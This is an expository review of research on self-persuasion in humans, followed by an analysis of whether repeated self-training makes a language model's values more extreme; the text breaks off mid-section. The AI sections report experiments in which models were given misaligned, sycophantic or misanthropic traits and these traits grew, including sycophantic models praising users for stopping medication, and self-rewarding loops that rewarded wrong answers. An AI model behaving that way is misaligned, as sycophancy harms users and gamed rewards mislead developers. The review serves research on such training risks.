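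In their 1956 follow-up, students who read a script silently and then improvised a talk from it changed their opinions more than students who read the script aloud. Working out what to say evidently mattered more than saying the words. The effort may also make the change last longer. In a 1967 experiment by William Watts, writing an argument and reading one had similar effects at first, but the writers' new opinions persisted better over the next six weeks.

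In Janis's explanation, which he called biased scanning, a person who accepts the task of arguing for a position searches memory for points that support it and neglects the rest. Suppose a woman knows five reasons to tell her sister that the sister's novel is bad and five equally good reasons not to. Asked to argue for candour, she recalls four of the reasons for it and one against. If she then judges by the reasons she has recalled, 80 per cent of them favour candour. If she remembered that she had searched mainly for one side, she could correct for this and return to an even split. Biased scanning therefore changes an opinion only if the person fails to allow for the bias in the search.

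Other explanations are compatible with this one. People may trust arguments more when they thought of them themselves, and they can choose the arguments they find most convincing.

### Debating competitions

Competitive debaters argue for positions they have not chosen, so tournaments are a natural place to test self-persuasion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each team to support or oppose a motion. The debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and filled in a survey just before the debate and usually another just after.

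In the survey, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side of the debate. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement concerned how many British people thought that the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams supporting the motion would win most of the other debates on it, so their own skill didn't affect the answer. More accurate estimates of both kinds gave them a better chance of winning money. Finally, they divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

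| Measure | Gap between the two sides before the debate | The same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the supporting side (0–100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence that the supporting side would win elsewhere (0–100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 |
| Donation favouring the supporting side (−4 to +4) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The gaps in belief and confidence are clear, but the gap in donations before the debate could easily be due to chance. Each gap is the difference between two groups arguing opposite sides, so if both sides moved equally, a typical debater moved only about half that much.

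The change was fairly durable. At the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day, after debaters had argued about at least one unrelated motion. The gap was still 80 per cent as large as straight after the debate. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 for the less experienced, but were just as biased in their confidence. The tournaments' judges predicted the bias and even overestimated its effect on factual beliefs.

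The debates help distinguish dissonance from self-persuasion, since the results of the 2024 replication fitted both. Everyone knows that the sides are assigned at random, so debaters have an obvious outside reason for taking theirs. They can learn nothing about their own attitudes from the assignment, and they should have little inconsistency to explain. Their beliefs shifted anyway, which neither self-perception nor dissonance theory readily predicts.

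The shifts in the debates were much smaller than those in the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations across seven laboratory studies of people who had a reason to persuade or negotiate, and the average across their own three measures was about a fifth of that. They suggest that journals have favoured large effects and that laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed. Effects also varied by topic in the debates. The effect on factual beliefs was 0.83 standard deviations for a motion on private military companies and −0.28 for one on seizing empty homes, so an experiment on a single topic is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

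### Biased search and the wish to win

Debaters searched one-sidedly for arguments. Before the debate, they had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 44 per cent of the effect on confidence but only 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs. These shares are rough, because nobody randomly assigned the number of arguments and the count doesn't measure their quality. Even so, biased search is probably not the whole explanation.

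A 1995 bargaining experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues gives more direct evidence about how people handle information. Pairs of participants read the same file on an invented court case and then negotiated a settlement as opponents. Some learned their side before reading the file and others afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading disagreed more about what would be fair and what a judge would award, by 1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations. Everyone had a side by the time they answered, so a simple wish to favour it cannot explain the difference. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and found effects of 0.65 and 0.39, about half the original size on average.

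People's judgment may shift even if they produce no arguments. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) told participants about Harrison, a finance director on trial for embezzling $1.5 million, and stated plainly whether he had done it. They then assigned each participant to defend or prosecute him in a computer game, with a bonus for the best players. The game involved no reasoning, since defenders only had to press the space bar to remove the word "guilty" from the screen.

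Participants also read about good and bad things Harrison had done, such as returning extra change or stealing a bicycle, and said whether each reflected his true self. Defenders attributed 77 per cent of the good deeds and 33 per cent of the bad ones to his true self. Prosecutors attributed 48 per cent of the good deeds and 69 per cent of the bad ones to it.

Melnikoff and Strohminger ran ten such experiments with 3,104 people. In one, participants expected to write an advertisement for or against another player, and judged the player's character before writing. The bias also appeared when the researchers paid people to be accurate, and among professional lawyers. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that law students' predictions favoured their assigned side within 40 minutes. It made no difference to remind them that a prediction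 calls for a more neutral view than advocacy does.

The goal of defending a position can therefore bias people before they have thought of arguments for it. The arguments can also matter. In the 1956 experiment, those who improvised changed their attitudes more, although both groups presented the same position.

### Describing something to suit a listener

When people describe someone, they often adjust what they say to suit the listener's opinion of that person. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes showed in 1978 that this can change what the speaker remembers. Participants read about a man whose behaviour could be seen as good or bad. A typical passage, quoted by Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), says that he rarely changes his mind even when he probably should, which could seem persistent or stubborn. Participants then described the man to a listener who supposedly liked or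 disliked him.

In a study by Higgins and Rholes, participants read a text about a man and then described him more kindly to listeners who liked him. When they later recalled the text, their memories were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, which psychologists call the "saying-is-believing" effect. The bias appeared even when participants first tried to recall the text two weeks later. Those who expected to write a description but never did showed no such bias, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to produce it.

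Writing the description is not always enough either, as Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll found in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (2005). They had 65 students in Cologne describe a man called Michael so that a listener could pick him out from 30 others. Ten minutes after the students wrote their descriptions, the experimenter told them whether the listener had succeeded. Two coders then rated how favourable each student's memory of the original text was, from −5 to +5.

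| What the student heard | Listener liked Michael | Listener disliked Michael |
|---|---|---|
| The listener identified him | +0.84 | −0.63 |
| The listener failed to identify him | +0.16 | 0.00 |

The students had slanted their descriptions in both conditions, but their memories were biased only if the description had apparently worked. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people rely on a slanted description when they feel they share a view of reality with the listener. In their later experiments, the bias was also absent when the listener belonged to a different social group, and the speaker's trust in the listener's judgment helped explain the difference. Pinelli et al. (2022) had people communicate with several listeners who held different opinions, and found that their memories were biased only toward the opinion of the listener who had identified the person described.

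Todorov, in *Communication effects on memory and judgment*, found that a listener's attitude influenced the speaker's memory and judgment of a person through the description the speaker gave. When he openly instructed speakers to match the listener's attitude, their later opinions of the person they had described showed no bias, but their memories still did. People seem able to discount what they said under instruction when they form a judgment, but not to recover the details their description left out.

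Later experiments have mostly repeated the basic finding, though with small samples and some odd results. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) reports on 70 students in Tianjin who described people both online and face to face. The listener's attitude explained 89 per cent of the differences between students in how favourably they remembered the person, compared with about 27 per cent in Cologne after successful identification (an effect of 1.23 standard deviations). It explained less of the variation in the Tianjin students' descriptions (65 per cent) than in their memories, which is hard to explain if the descriptions caused the bias. The Tianjin result supports the direction of the effect but does not reliably estimate its size.

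Other studies also report effects only under certain conditions. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* examined messages to large audiences and found no overall effect of the audience's attitude. The attitude influenced people only when the audience seemed to share one view and to be trustworthy. *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication* reports biased recall for information related to a stereotype but not for neutral information. However, the difference in bias between the two was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that stereotypes strengthen the bias.

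### Thinking about an opinion

Abraham Tesser, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, studied what happens when people think about something they already have an opinion about. In a typical experiment, participants gave their opinion of a person or an issue, spent a short time either thinking about it or doing a distracting task, and then gave their opinion again. Those who had thought about the person or issue tended to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, although they had received no new information. This is called mere-thought polarization.

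Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, suggested that thought produces more ideas that agree with a person's initial attitude. Tesser argued that this requires a schema, an organized view of the subject from which the person can infer what else is likely to be true. If a man already thinks that a colleague is generous, his schema for generous people will lead him to infer that the colleague is also patient and loyal.

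Tesser and Christopher Leone tested this condition in 1977 with photographs of football tackles and women's clothes. They assumed that the men had more organized views about football, and the women about fashion. Thinking made the men's opinions more extreme mainly about football, and the women's mainly about fashion.

The effect of thinking on an attitude depends on how the person's ideas are organized. Suppose the man knows three good things about his colleague and one bad thing, so 75 per cent of what he knows is favourable. If each good trait suggests another, a few minutes of thought might add four good things and nothing bad, raising the share to 7 out of 8, or 88 per cent. If he instead spends the same time on unrelated aspects of the colleague's work and finds two good things and two bad, the share falls to 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent, and his opinion becomes more moderate.

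Experiments have found that thinking about something can make opinions of it either more moderate or more extreme. Patricia Linville reported in 1982 that people who considered six features of some biscuits before rating them gave less extreme ratings than people who considered two. Charles Judd and Cynthia Lusk showed in 1984 that considering more features moderates opinions if the features are unrelated, but makes opinions more extreme if the features tend to be good or bad together. Murray Millar and Tesser found in 1986 that thinking is also more likely to make opinions more extreme when people are committed to them.

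In experiments by Joshua Clarkson, Zakary Tormala and Leone (2011), polarization increased with thinking time only up to a point, then declined. They attributed the decline to people running out of good ideas and losing confidence in the ones they had.

Most of this research used small samples and measured opinions within minutes. Tesser and Cowan, for example, had 64 participants. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that thinking can make an opinion more extreme, and weaker evidence of how much the opinion changes or how long the change lasts.

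### Repeating an opinion

James Downing, Judd and Markus Brauer found in 1992 that people's attitudes became more extreme when they expressed them repeatedly. Brauer, Judd and Melissa Gliner later found similarly that members of discussion groups moved further towards the extreme the more often they repeated their views. This may help explain why groups of like-minded people tend to end a discussion with a stronger version of the opinion they started with.

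Repeating an attitude also makes it come to mind more easily. Martha Powell and Russell Fazio showed in 1984 that people who had expressed an attitude several times could report it more quickly afterwards. Fazio used this procedure for years and generally found that it did not make attitudes more extreme. An attitude can thus become stronger, meaning more likely to influence what a person does, while the person's rating stays the same. Repetition may be more likely to make an attitude more extreme if the person restates the reasons each time, and so has a chance to improve them, than if they only mark the same point on a scale.

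### Mixed evidence and reported change

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) carried out the best-known experiment on how people with strong views react to evidence. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment summaries of two studies, along with criticisms of each and replies to them. One study apparently showed that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other that it did not. Both groups rated the study that supported their view as better conducted and more convincing, a pattern called biased assimilation.

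After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups also said their views had become more extreme, with supporters favouring capital punishment more and opponents favouring it less. The finding became a standard explanation for political polarization.

The weakness is that Lord and colleagues measured the change by asking participants to compare their present attitude with the one they had held at the start. A supporter who rates capital punishment at 6 out of 7 both before and after reading may still report a shift in favour, because she has just found fault with the opposing study and may reasonably feel that her case is stronger. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with both this measure and direct ratings before and after reading. They again found biased assimilation, and participants again said that they had become more extreme, but the direct ratings did not show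 a corresponding change.

Direct ratings also have a limitation, because people who start near the end of a scale have little room to become more extreme. But in later experiments with much larger samples, opinions generally moved towards the evidence, even when it contradicted them. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) gave people evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, both supporters and opponents tended to move slightly towards the side it favoured. People do judge evidence more favourably when it agrees with them, but this usually seems to slow their change of mind rather than reverse it.

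### What keeps an opinion from becoming more extreme

If one-sided thinking strengthens opinions, thinking about the other side should weaken the effect. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the opposite conclusion. Asking people to be fair did little to reduce their bias, as in Spamann's experiment with law students. Asking them to consider the opposite result largely removed it, probably because this gave them a specific task that changed what they looked for.

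Contact with the object can also help. Tesser found in 1976 that thinking about an object polarized people's opinions less when it was in front of them than when they had to imagine it, because they could not so easily invent features it plainly lacked. The failed identification in Cologne worked similarly, by giving speakers a reason to doubt their own description.

Hearing opposing arguments is a less reliable correction. After an hour of debate, participants in the online tournaments could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8, but their assigned side still affected their beliefs and confidence about as much as before. Differences linked to their politics did shrink. Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched the motion believed the facts supporting it more than other debaters did, by 4.6 points. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points, though both figures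 are uncertain by several points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing the assigned positions but not the political ones, which many debaters had been assigned to argue against.

Opinions are therefore most likely to strengthen when people produce reasons for only one side, keep returning to those reasons, and meet nothing that makes them doubt their conclusion. An opponent's arguments may not make them doubt it while they are still trying to win.

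## Whether self-training makes a model's values more extreme

People often come to hold a more extreme version of an opinion just by thinking about it, as in Tesser's experiments on mere-thought polarization. Repeated self-training does not make a model's values more extreme by default. A trait grows stronger over successive rounds, which is called amplification, when each round builds on the last and something in the training loop keeps favouring that trait.

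### Imitation, selection and restarts

Suppose a model recommends candour in 60 per cent of its answers. If a developer trains it to imitate an unselected sample of those answers, the share stays at 60 per cent on average.

A single sample will differ from the average by chance, typically by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* answers, or about 5 percentage points for 100 answers. Each round starts where the last one ended, so the errors accumulate. After ten rounds the share of candid answers will typically be about 15 points from where it began, with no overall tendency towards candour or tact. If the process runs long enough, the model has a 60 per cent chance of ending up always candid and otherwise ends up never candid.

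Now suppose the developer keeps candid answers twice as often as tactful ones. The odds of candour, *p*/(1 − *p*), then double in each round. Over three rounds they rise from 60/40, or 1.5, to 3, 6 and 12, so the share of candid answers rises from 60 per cent to 75, 86 and 92 per cent.

If the developer instead discards the trained model after each round and goes back to the original, the share is 75 per cent every time, because the original writes new answers and the same selection doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3. But if a fresh copy of the original learns from answers that the previous trained model wrote, the data can carry the trait forward even though the weights do not.

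### The same growth in terms of reward

Preference training usually has a built-in brake. As Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, set out, the standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective gives each answer *y* a probability of

p_new(*y*) = p_ref(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

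where r(*y*) is the reward for the answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every candid answer earns *d* more than every tactful one, Z cancels out and

new odds = reference odds × exp(*d*/β)

With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.07, the multiplier is exp(0.7), or about 2, which is the doubling in the example. The multiplier applies again in every round if the reference is always the previous round's model, but only once if the reference is always the original model and the reward stays the same.

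*d* can be positive even if the judge doesn't like the trait. Hahm and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer certain prompts in two ways, with good answers that used the word "AI" and poorer ones that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst of each set. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19 per cent to 100 per cent, yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time. The word spread because the better answers contained it. When the researchers removed that link, selecting the best answers no longer increased its use. In the same way, a judge of writing quality could make a model more candid if the model happened to write its candid answers better.

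### When the judge changes with the model

In self-judgment, the reward can change as the model does. Putting the log-probability reward from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* into the formula, with the current model as the reference, gives

p_new(*y*) ∝ p_old(*y*)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, each round squares every probability and then rescales them. With only one candid and one tactful answer, the odds of candour go from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1 and 25.6. They less than double in the first round but more than double in each later one, because the judge's preference strengthens along with the trait.

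| Procedure | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without selection, on average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fixed selection, continuing from the last model | 60 | 75 | 86 | 92 |
| Fixed selection, restarting from the original | 60 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Current model as judge, continuing from the last model | 60 | 69 | 84 | 96 |
| Current model as judge, restarting from the original | 60 | 69 | 77 | 84 |

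The last row shows that a restart does not stop the growth in this example if the latest model is still the judge. This kind of judge pushes the model further towards whichever side it already leans, so if candour started at 40 per cent, it would fall to 31, 16 and then 4 per cent.

That holds only if each side has a single answer. Suppose 60 per cent of the model's advice is candid, spread evenly over six wordings at 10 per cent each, and 40 per cent is tactful, spread over two wordings at 20 per cent each. The judge scores each tactful answer higher because it is more probable than any candid one. The candid share falls to 43 per cent after one round and 16 per cent after two. A judge that rewards typical text can therefore weaken the value that most of the model's answers expressed, while also making the answers less varied.

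### Seven traits over repeated rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of amplification among these experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. They gave models one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss", misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misanthropy. They then trained each successive model on its predecessor's output.

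GPT-4o-mini rated each trait from 1 to 100 in the models' answers to 12 prompts, such as a request for advice on making friends. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplified if the rating in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the rating of the first model with the trait. They chose this threshold to exceed the random variation in the ratings.

They used three training methods: fine-tuning on answers to users, fine-tuning on free-form documents, and direct preference optimization (DPO).

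| Training | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Mostly the original model | Traits usually persist or fade |
| Fine-tuning on documents | The original model | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Fine-tuning on documents | The previous model | No significant amplification |
| DPO | The previous model | Reliable growth, by an amount that depends on the trait |
| DPO | The original model | Little or no growth |

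In the first method, whether a trait grew depended on small details of the setup. The lucky trait grew when the researchers created it with 24 examples and then sampled 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 examples, it had nearly disappeared by the sixth round. With enough data, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, in some runs for at least 20 rounds.

Roe and colleagues also repeated the amplified runs with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that started from the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained that model. The second figure makes the growth look somewhat more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models barely had the trait to begin with.

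Chance may explain some of the amplified runs. In the simple model of imitation above, a share of 60 per cent would typically move by about 21 points over six rounds with 30 answers per round, but by only about 4 points with 1,000. The comparison is rough because Roe and colleagues measured a rating, not a share. Chance is a poor explanation for the growth in hopelessness, which recurred in 20 of 30 repeats that used the same first model and the standard restarts.

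The 12 amplified document runs came from four models of different sizes. Five were for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In some cases the amplification recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or the learning rate, so not all the results were flukes of a single setting.

### Growth under preference optimization

The DPO experiments gave a much clearer result. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When training continued from the latest model, the bliss and lucky traits increased strongly, sometimes reaching an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back. When every round restarted from the original, Roe and colleagues saw growth only with an unusually aggressive setting, and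 the growth stopped after the second round.

They conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training after the initial training is complete, and suggest limiting how many rounds build on one another. But in their own experiments, continual training on documents did not amplify the traits, so continual training alone is not enough. DPO differed in that it included a contrast with an older model that had less of the trait.

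In these DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's answer as the better one without anyone judging the answers, to represent users who consistently prefer newer output. The experiments therefore show the effect of imposing a preference for the model's own recent answers, but do not test whether a model judging freely would develop one.

This labelling has a similar effect to a judge whose preference grows. Suppose the original model is candid 60 per cent of the time and the latest one 75 per cent. When one answer is candid and the other tactful, the candid one comes from the latest model, and so wins, 67 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.40 / (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60)). Once the latest model is candid 92 per cent of the time, the candid answer wins 89 per cent of these pairs. In the loop built by Yuan and colleagues, both answers came from the same model, so candour would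 grow only if the judge favoured it or something correlated with it.

### The cost in coherence

Amplification often made the models worse at writing. One lucky model reached nearly the highest possible rating by writing little except luck-related emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Continual DPO did less damage. Coherence ratings mostly stayed high, although the sentences in one bliss run had become very short by the fourth round.

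Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice a model that had stopped making sense. But this protection is incomplete even without DPO, because some models that became more sycophantic under ordinary fine-tuning still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

The models had up to 70 billion parameters, but the DPO experiments used a model with 4 billion and at most a few hundred answers per round. Larger and more varied training sets might give different results.

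### The earlier theory of iterated learning

An earlier theory suggested that growth was inevitable. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied iterated learning, in which each member of a chain learns from what the previous member produced. Psychologists have long used such chains to study people. Frederic Bartlett used them to expose hidden biases as early as 1932, according to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016).

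Ren and colleagues modelled each learner as starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible explanations of what it sees, and updating it by Bayes' rule. They argued that after enough generations the learners settle on an explanation at a peak of the prior, so that a slight initial bias becomes total. The proof assumes that

- all learners start with the same prior;
- each one commits to the single most probable explanation before producing data for the next;
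- each one receives enough data;
- any selection between generations rules an explanation either in or out.

The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose advisers are either candid, recommending candour 80 per cent of the time, or tactful, recommending it 20 per cent of the time. A learner starts out 85 per cent sure that candid is the right kind to be, then sees one tactful answer. Its confidence falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.12), or 59 per cent. If it commits to the more likely kind, it still becomes candid, and so does every learner after it, so the 85 per cent leaning becomes a certainty.

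If each learner instead picks a kind at random, in proportion to these probabilities, 85 per cent of the learners will be candid in the long run, so the chain reproduces the prior without exaggerating it. Chazelle and Wang describe chains of rational Bayesian learners as a method of drawing samples from a fixed distribution. Even commitment does not guarantee growth in so small an example. With a prior of 60 per cent, one tactful answer would lower the probability of the candid kind to 27 per cent, and the learner would choose the tactful kind.

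Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real training breaks several of their assumptions, but their experiments mostly showed the predicted growth. In one, a language model repeatedly invented acronyms, each time after seeing its previous batch. The share that were common English words rose to 94 per cent when 4 of the first 20 examples were common words, and to 44 per cent when only 2 were. Passing on only the uncommon acronyms kept the share at or below 50 per cent.

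These changes took place in the prompt, with the weights fixed. Ren and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with repeated rounds of DPO, using another model to judge helpfulness, and Llama's answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but too strict an instruction about length made the answers less helpful.

The theory conflicts less with the results of Roe and colleagues than it first appears to. They introduced most of their traits with a small number of examples, then started each round from a model that lacked them. By the theory, such traits should fade, because they were in the data but not in the prior. A developer who trains a model on its existing values would be in the opposite position, because each round starts from a model that already has them. This is an inference, which an experiment could test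 by measuring traits that a model had before any fine-tuning.

### Tests on natural language

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used ordinary text to test predictions from iterated learning. They ran Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B through ten generations, with 50,000 generated passages in each, and fine-tuned every generation from the same base model. One measure was compositionality, which here means how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures.

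Without any selection, compositionality rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the first passages were already highly regular, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. Keeping the best 70 per cent of the passages prevented the eventual fall, but keeping a random 70 per cent did not. A separate model judged which passages were best by testing whether a reader could recover their content.

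Although compositionality is not a value, the pattern matters for experiments on values, because an experiment stopped after three generations would have shown only steady growth. The result also shows that resetting the weights does not by itself stop changes from accumulating, since the data carried them from one generation to the next.

### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that a model's existing political leaning grew steadily. They had GPT-2, a small language model, write continuations of 1,518 American news articles, drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A separate classifier labelled each continuation's political leaning. Before any fine-tuning, 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning, 47.9 per cent were centrist and about 5 per cent were left-leaning.

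Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 per cent. The researchers then trained each generation on articles from the one before, and the share peaked at 67.6 per cent in the sixth. The first increase occurred without synthetic text, so repeated training may itself have contributed to the rise. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in synthetic biographies, includes a control for this, a model trained repeatedly on human text alone.

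Several differences could explain why this trait grew when most of those studied by Roe and colleagues did not. GPT-2 already had the leaning, whereas Roe and colleagues had to introduce the traits they tested. Wang and colleagues also generated text deterministically, so the model wrote the same continuation each time. If it did so by always choosing the most likely next word, this was a hidden form of selection, because a word with a probability of 60 per cent would be chosen every time. HackerNoon's *Measuring Political Bias in GPT-2*, which reproduces part of the study by Wang and colleagues, also describes each round as further training of the same model, not a restart.

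A simulation by Wang and colleagues supports the view that selection matters. They fitted a series of statistical distributions, each to samples from the one before. With ordinary fitting and very large samples, the distribution stayed stable over ten generations. When they gave more weight to values that were likely under the previous distribution, it moved towards the original bias and became narrower.

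The measurements for later generations are also less reliable, because it can be hard to say what political view the text expresses. One tenth-generation article consisted largely of "the president" repeated over and over, yet the classifier gave it a 58 per cent probability of leaning right.

### A stronger trait or less variety

Training on generated text often causes model collapse, in which rare kinds of output disappear and quality falls. Collapse can look like amplification of a trait. If a model loses most of its wordings, for example, its rate of candour rises or falls depending on whether the remaining ones happen to be candid or tactful. Researchers therefore need to measure the trait separately from the variety of outputs, and to repeat the run. Chance losses should raise the trait in some runs and lower it in others, while a consistent preference should move it in the same direction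 in most runs.

A model's bias can grow without its writing getting worse. Adding some real articles to each round stopped GPT-2's writing from deteriorating, but in a version that began with centrist articles, the centrist share still grew from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent. The added articles were also centrist, which may have contributed to the growth. Wang and colleagues also report that mostly different neurons tracked bias and quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked bias and 1,033 tracked quality, with 389 in both groups. That overlap is close to the 364 or so expected by chance if the groups were unrelated, which suggests two independent changes more than two opposed ones.

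Roe and colleagues estimated how many plausible next words a model had, on average, at each point in an answer. Under continual DPO, this number at first rose along with the lucky trait, so the models were expressing the trait in more varied ways. The number fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence broke down.

### Whether judges favour their own answers more over time

Free self-judgment would be most likely to amplify a value if models prefer their own way of answering and this preference grows. There is fairly good evidence for the preference, but the size of the preference is disputed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Seven still showed this bias without the grading rubric.

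Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 per cent, so hiding the author would not have removed it. In the word tests by Lehr and colleagues, by contrast, the assigned name mattered greatly. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own, which would make sense if they were responding to a familiar style.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments on self-preference and attributed 89.6 per cent of the measured effect, on average, to uncertainty in the judges. For example, a judge that cannot tell which of two answers is right may guess, and half of its guesses will favour its own mistakes. After correction for this uncertainty, half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant.

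Guessing explains the medical results less convincingly. It would move a model's answers towards the middle of the ranking, helping weak models and hurting strong ones. But all eight judges favoured themselves. Some real self-preference probably remains, though it may be much smaller than earlier experiments suggested.

A model's bias toward its own output can grow when it revises that output repeatedly. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) examined six model families that revised their own work in translation and other tasks. The text became more fluent but not necessarily more accurate, while the models increasingly overrated it and favoured their own style. The bias grew less in larger models, and outside feedback reduced it considerably.

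*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found a similar drift in reinforcement learning with self-generated rewards. Errors in the reward accumulated during training, and a growing share of them were rewards for wrong answers, which did more harm than failing to reward right ones. But in the loop built by Yuan and colleagues, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose over two rounds, so a judge does not always get worse as the model trains.

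One way to prevent the drift is to keep the judge fixed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge so that its stated confidence matched how often it was right, then froze it while a small Qwen model trained on its scores. The model's answers changed, but the gap between reward and accuracy stayed about the same, and the average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. The experiment used questions with known answers, so it does not show that a frozen judge of values would be equally reliable. Freezing the judge also would not remove a bias it already had. In the earlier example, a fixed preference for candour still raises candour's share from 60 to 92 per cent in three rounds if each round continues from the last.

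## Whether values become more explicit and more consistent

Training can change a value without making it stronger. A model might become better at saying what it will do, or it might start giving the same advice in more situations. People who reflect on their choices often seem to improve in both ways. But experiments suggest that explaining an attitude can make what people say about it a worse guide to their behaviour, and that the reasons behind a decision may agree only because they have shifted to fit it.

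### Explaining an attitude

In 1984, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues had students try some puzzles and rate how interesting they were. Some students wrote down why they felt as they did about the puzzles before rating them. When everyone was then free to play with the puzzles, the ratings predicted how long students spent on each one, but much less well for those who had written reasons. The team found a similar pattern with dating couples, where students' ratings of their relationship predicted whether it would last several more months, unless they had just listed reasons why it was going as it was.

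Listing reasons can also change what people choose. In 1993, Wilson and colleagues offered female students a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a famous painting or a humorous one. Among those who first wrote down what they liked and disliked about the posters, 36 per cent took a humorous one, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their choice than the others were.

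Wilson's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. Suppose a man likes a café for its atmosphere, but finds it easiest to describe the slow service and high prices. After writing these down, he bases his stated attitude on them and gives the café a poor rating. He still goes back the next day because he likes the atmosphere, which he left off the list.

The samples were small, and Wilson's team found less disruption among people who knew a subject well. Still, the experiments show why having more to say about a value does not make it more explicit, because a value counts as explicit here only if the statement of it predicts conduct.

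### Reasons that shift to fit a choice

In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) studied how people's separate reasons come to agree. They asked 80 students to rate how desirable and how important various job features were, such as a short commute. The students then imagined job offers from two department stores. Splendor offered an 18-minute commute and a private office, but a salary slightly below average and little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $40,800 and gave more holiday, but offered a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

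The researchers randomly placed one of the stores in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. The location decided most of the choices, as 92 per cent of students chose Splendor when it had the good location and only 28 per cent when it had the bad one. When the students rated the original features again, they rated those of the job they had chosen more favourably and those of the other job less favourably, even though a lively neighbourhood gave them no reason to value, for example, an office more. The ratings also agreed more closely with one another and with the decision. A measure of this agreement, with a maximum of 1, rose from −0.22 to 0.48.

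In a second experiment with 80 students, Simon and colleagues left out the location and asked the students to delay their decision because one of the stores might be sold. The students rated the features again while they waited. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from −1 to +1, where higher numbers favour Splendor's features.

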